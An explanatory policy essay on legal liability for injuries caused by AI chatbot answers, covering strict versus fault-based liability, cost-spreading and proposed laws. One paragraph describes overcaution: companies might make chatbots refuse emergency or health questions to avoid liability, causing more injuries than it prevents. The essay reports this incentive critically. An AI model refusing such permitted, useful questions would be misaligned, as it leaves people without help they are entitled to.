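Supporters of wider liability argue that companies take more care when they have to pay for harm. The AI LEAD Act's full name, which begins "Aligning Incentives", reflects this argument. Lawyers' advice to their clients is some evidence for it. After the Hamm decision, DLA Piper emphasised testing, monitoring and auditing chatbots. But some precautions protect only the company. Liang recommends keeping a record of every version of the on-screen warnings, which may help win a lawsuit but doesn't make users more likely to read them.

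The other argument is about who can best afford the loss. The European Parliament and Council regard liability without fault as the only adequate way to share the risks of modern technology fairly. A $1 million loss would probably ruin an injured person who had to bear it alone. If 1,000 people a year each received $1 million for injuries caused by ChatGPT's health advice, the cost spread over the 300 million people who ask it about health in a week would be about $3.30 each per year.

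On the other side, Eric Goldman and the Hangzhou judges worry about the AI industry, while OpenAI's Drew Pusateri worries about people who find chatbots useful. Wagner argues instead that product liability is badly suited to information, because a court deciding whether a product is defective has no good way to weigh freedom of information against a person's other rights. His objection is strongest for disputed opinions and reports about other people, and weaker for drug doses, because nobody has much interest in receiving an incorrect dose figure.

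The most serious practical risk is that companies will avoid liability by refusing to answer. In the earlier example, ChatGPT's answers about emergencies caused 64 injuries a day and prevented 147. A company that had to pay for the 64 injuries would get no credit for preventing the 147. If it refused all such questions, it would owe nothing, but there would be 83 more injuries a day. New York's bill would give companies an especially strong reason to refuse, because it targets substantive answers even when they are correct.

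A law can avoid much of this problem by making a company pay only when a reasonable precaution it didn't take would have prevented the harm. The company can then add the precaution and keep answering questions. A chatbot that checks every herbicide against its label is more useful to farmers than one that won't discuss herbicides. But the injured person has to identify the missing precaution, and the company holds most of the evidence. That burden would be fairer if people who sue for fault had the same access to test records that the Product Liability Directive gives its claimants, and companies still wouldn't have to pay for every wrong answer.
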